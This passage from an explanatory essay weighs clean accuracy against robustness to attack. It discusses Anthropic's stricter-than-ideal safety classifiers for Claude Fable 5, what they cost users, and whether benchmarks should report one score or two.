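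In June 2026, Anthropic accepted a much larger loss when it released Claude Fable 5. Its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, and most requests about biology and chemistry, to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and the company acknowledged that the classifiers were stricter than ideal and would catch some harmless requests. Users still get an answer from the weaker model, so the loss is smaller than with a refusal. The decision followed the minimum-robustness rule, because Anthropic had said it would release models this capable to everyone only once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, though it did not state that minimum as a number.

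Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knowingly accepted many false alarms because misuse in biology could be catastrophic. In the formula's terms, it judged k to be very large. The August post also announced an update that cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, so much of the original loss was avoidable in the long run. But the better classifier didn't exist in June, and Anthropic's alternative was to delay the release by weeks or months. The post gives no comparable figures for resistance to attack, so readers can't tell whether the new classifier resists attack as well as the old one. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic again chose to block some harmless cybersecurity requests because the model was more capable in that area, though it reported fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's launch.

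The average of under 5% of sessions also doesn't show how much the loss varied between users. A biologist would have lost much of the benefit of the new model, while a novelist might never have noticed the safeguards. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards active.

### One number or two?

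Bunzel avoids combining the loss of clean accuracy and the robust accuracy into a single score, because any such score loses information. For example, a model with 90% clean accuracy and 50% accuracy under attack has the same average as one with 80% and 60%, but the first is better where attacks are rare and the second where they are common. Harm may also grow faster than the number of errors. Bunzel suggests that a company might accept a 2-point loss in return for protection against attacks but find a model with a 10-point loss unusable. The break-even formula, however, treats the 10-point loss as exactly five times as bad.

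Somebody has to choose a model, and every choice implies a weighting. An organization that replaces the ordinary model with the smaller LipNeXt to reduce overall harm is treating k × p/(1 − p) as at least 0.15, the ratio of the accuracy lost to the accuracy gained (11.0/73.2). Suppose it then rejects another safeguard against the same attacks that loses 2 points of ordinary accuracy and gains 40 under attack. That implies a value of 0.05 or less, so the two decisions are inconsistent unless the organization has some other reason, such as fairness between groups of users. Writing down the weights makes such mistakes easier to find.

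Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different situations. A benchmark's readers face different attack rates and harms, so its publisher should report clean and robust accuracy separately. An organization deploying a model has a particular use in mind, and it should state the attack rates and relative harms it assumed so others can redo the calculation when circumstances change.
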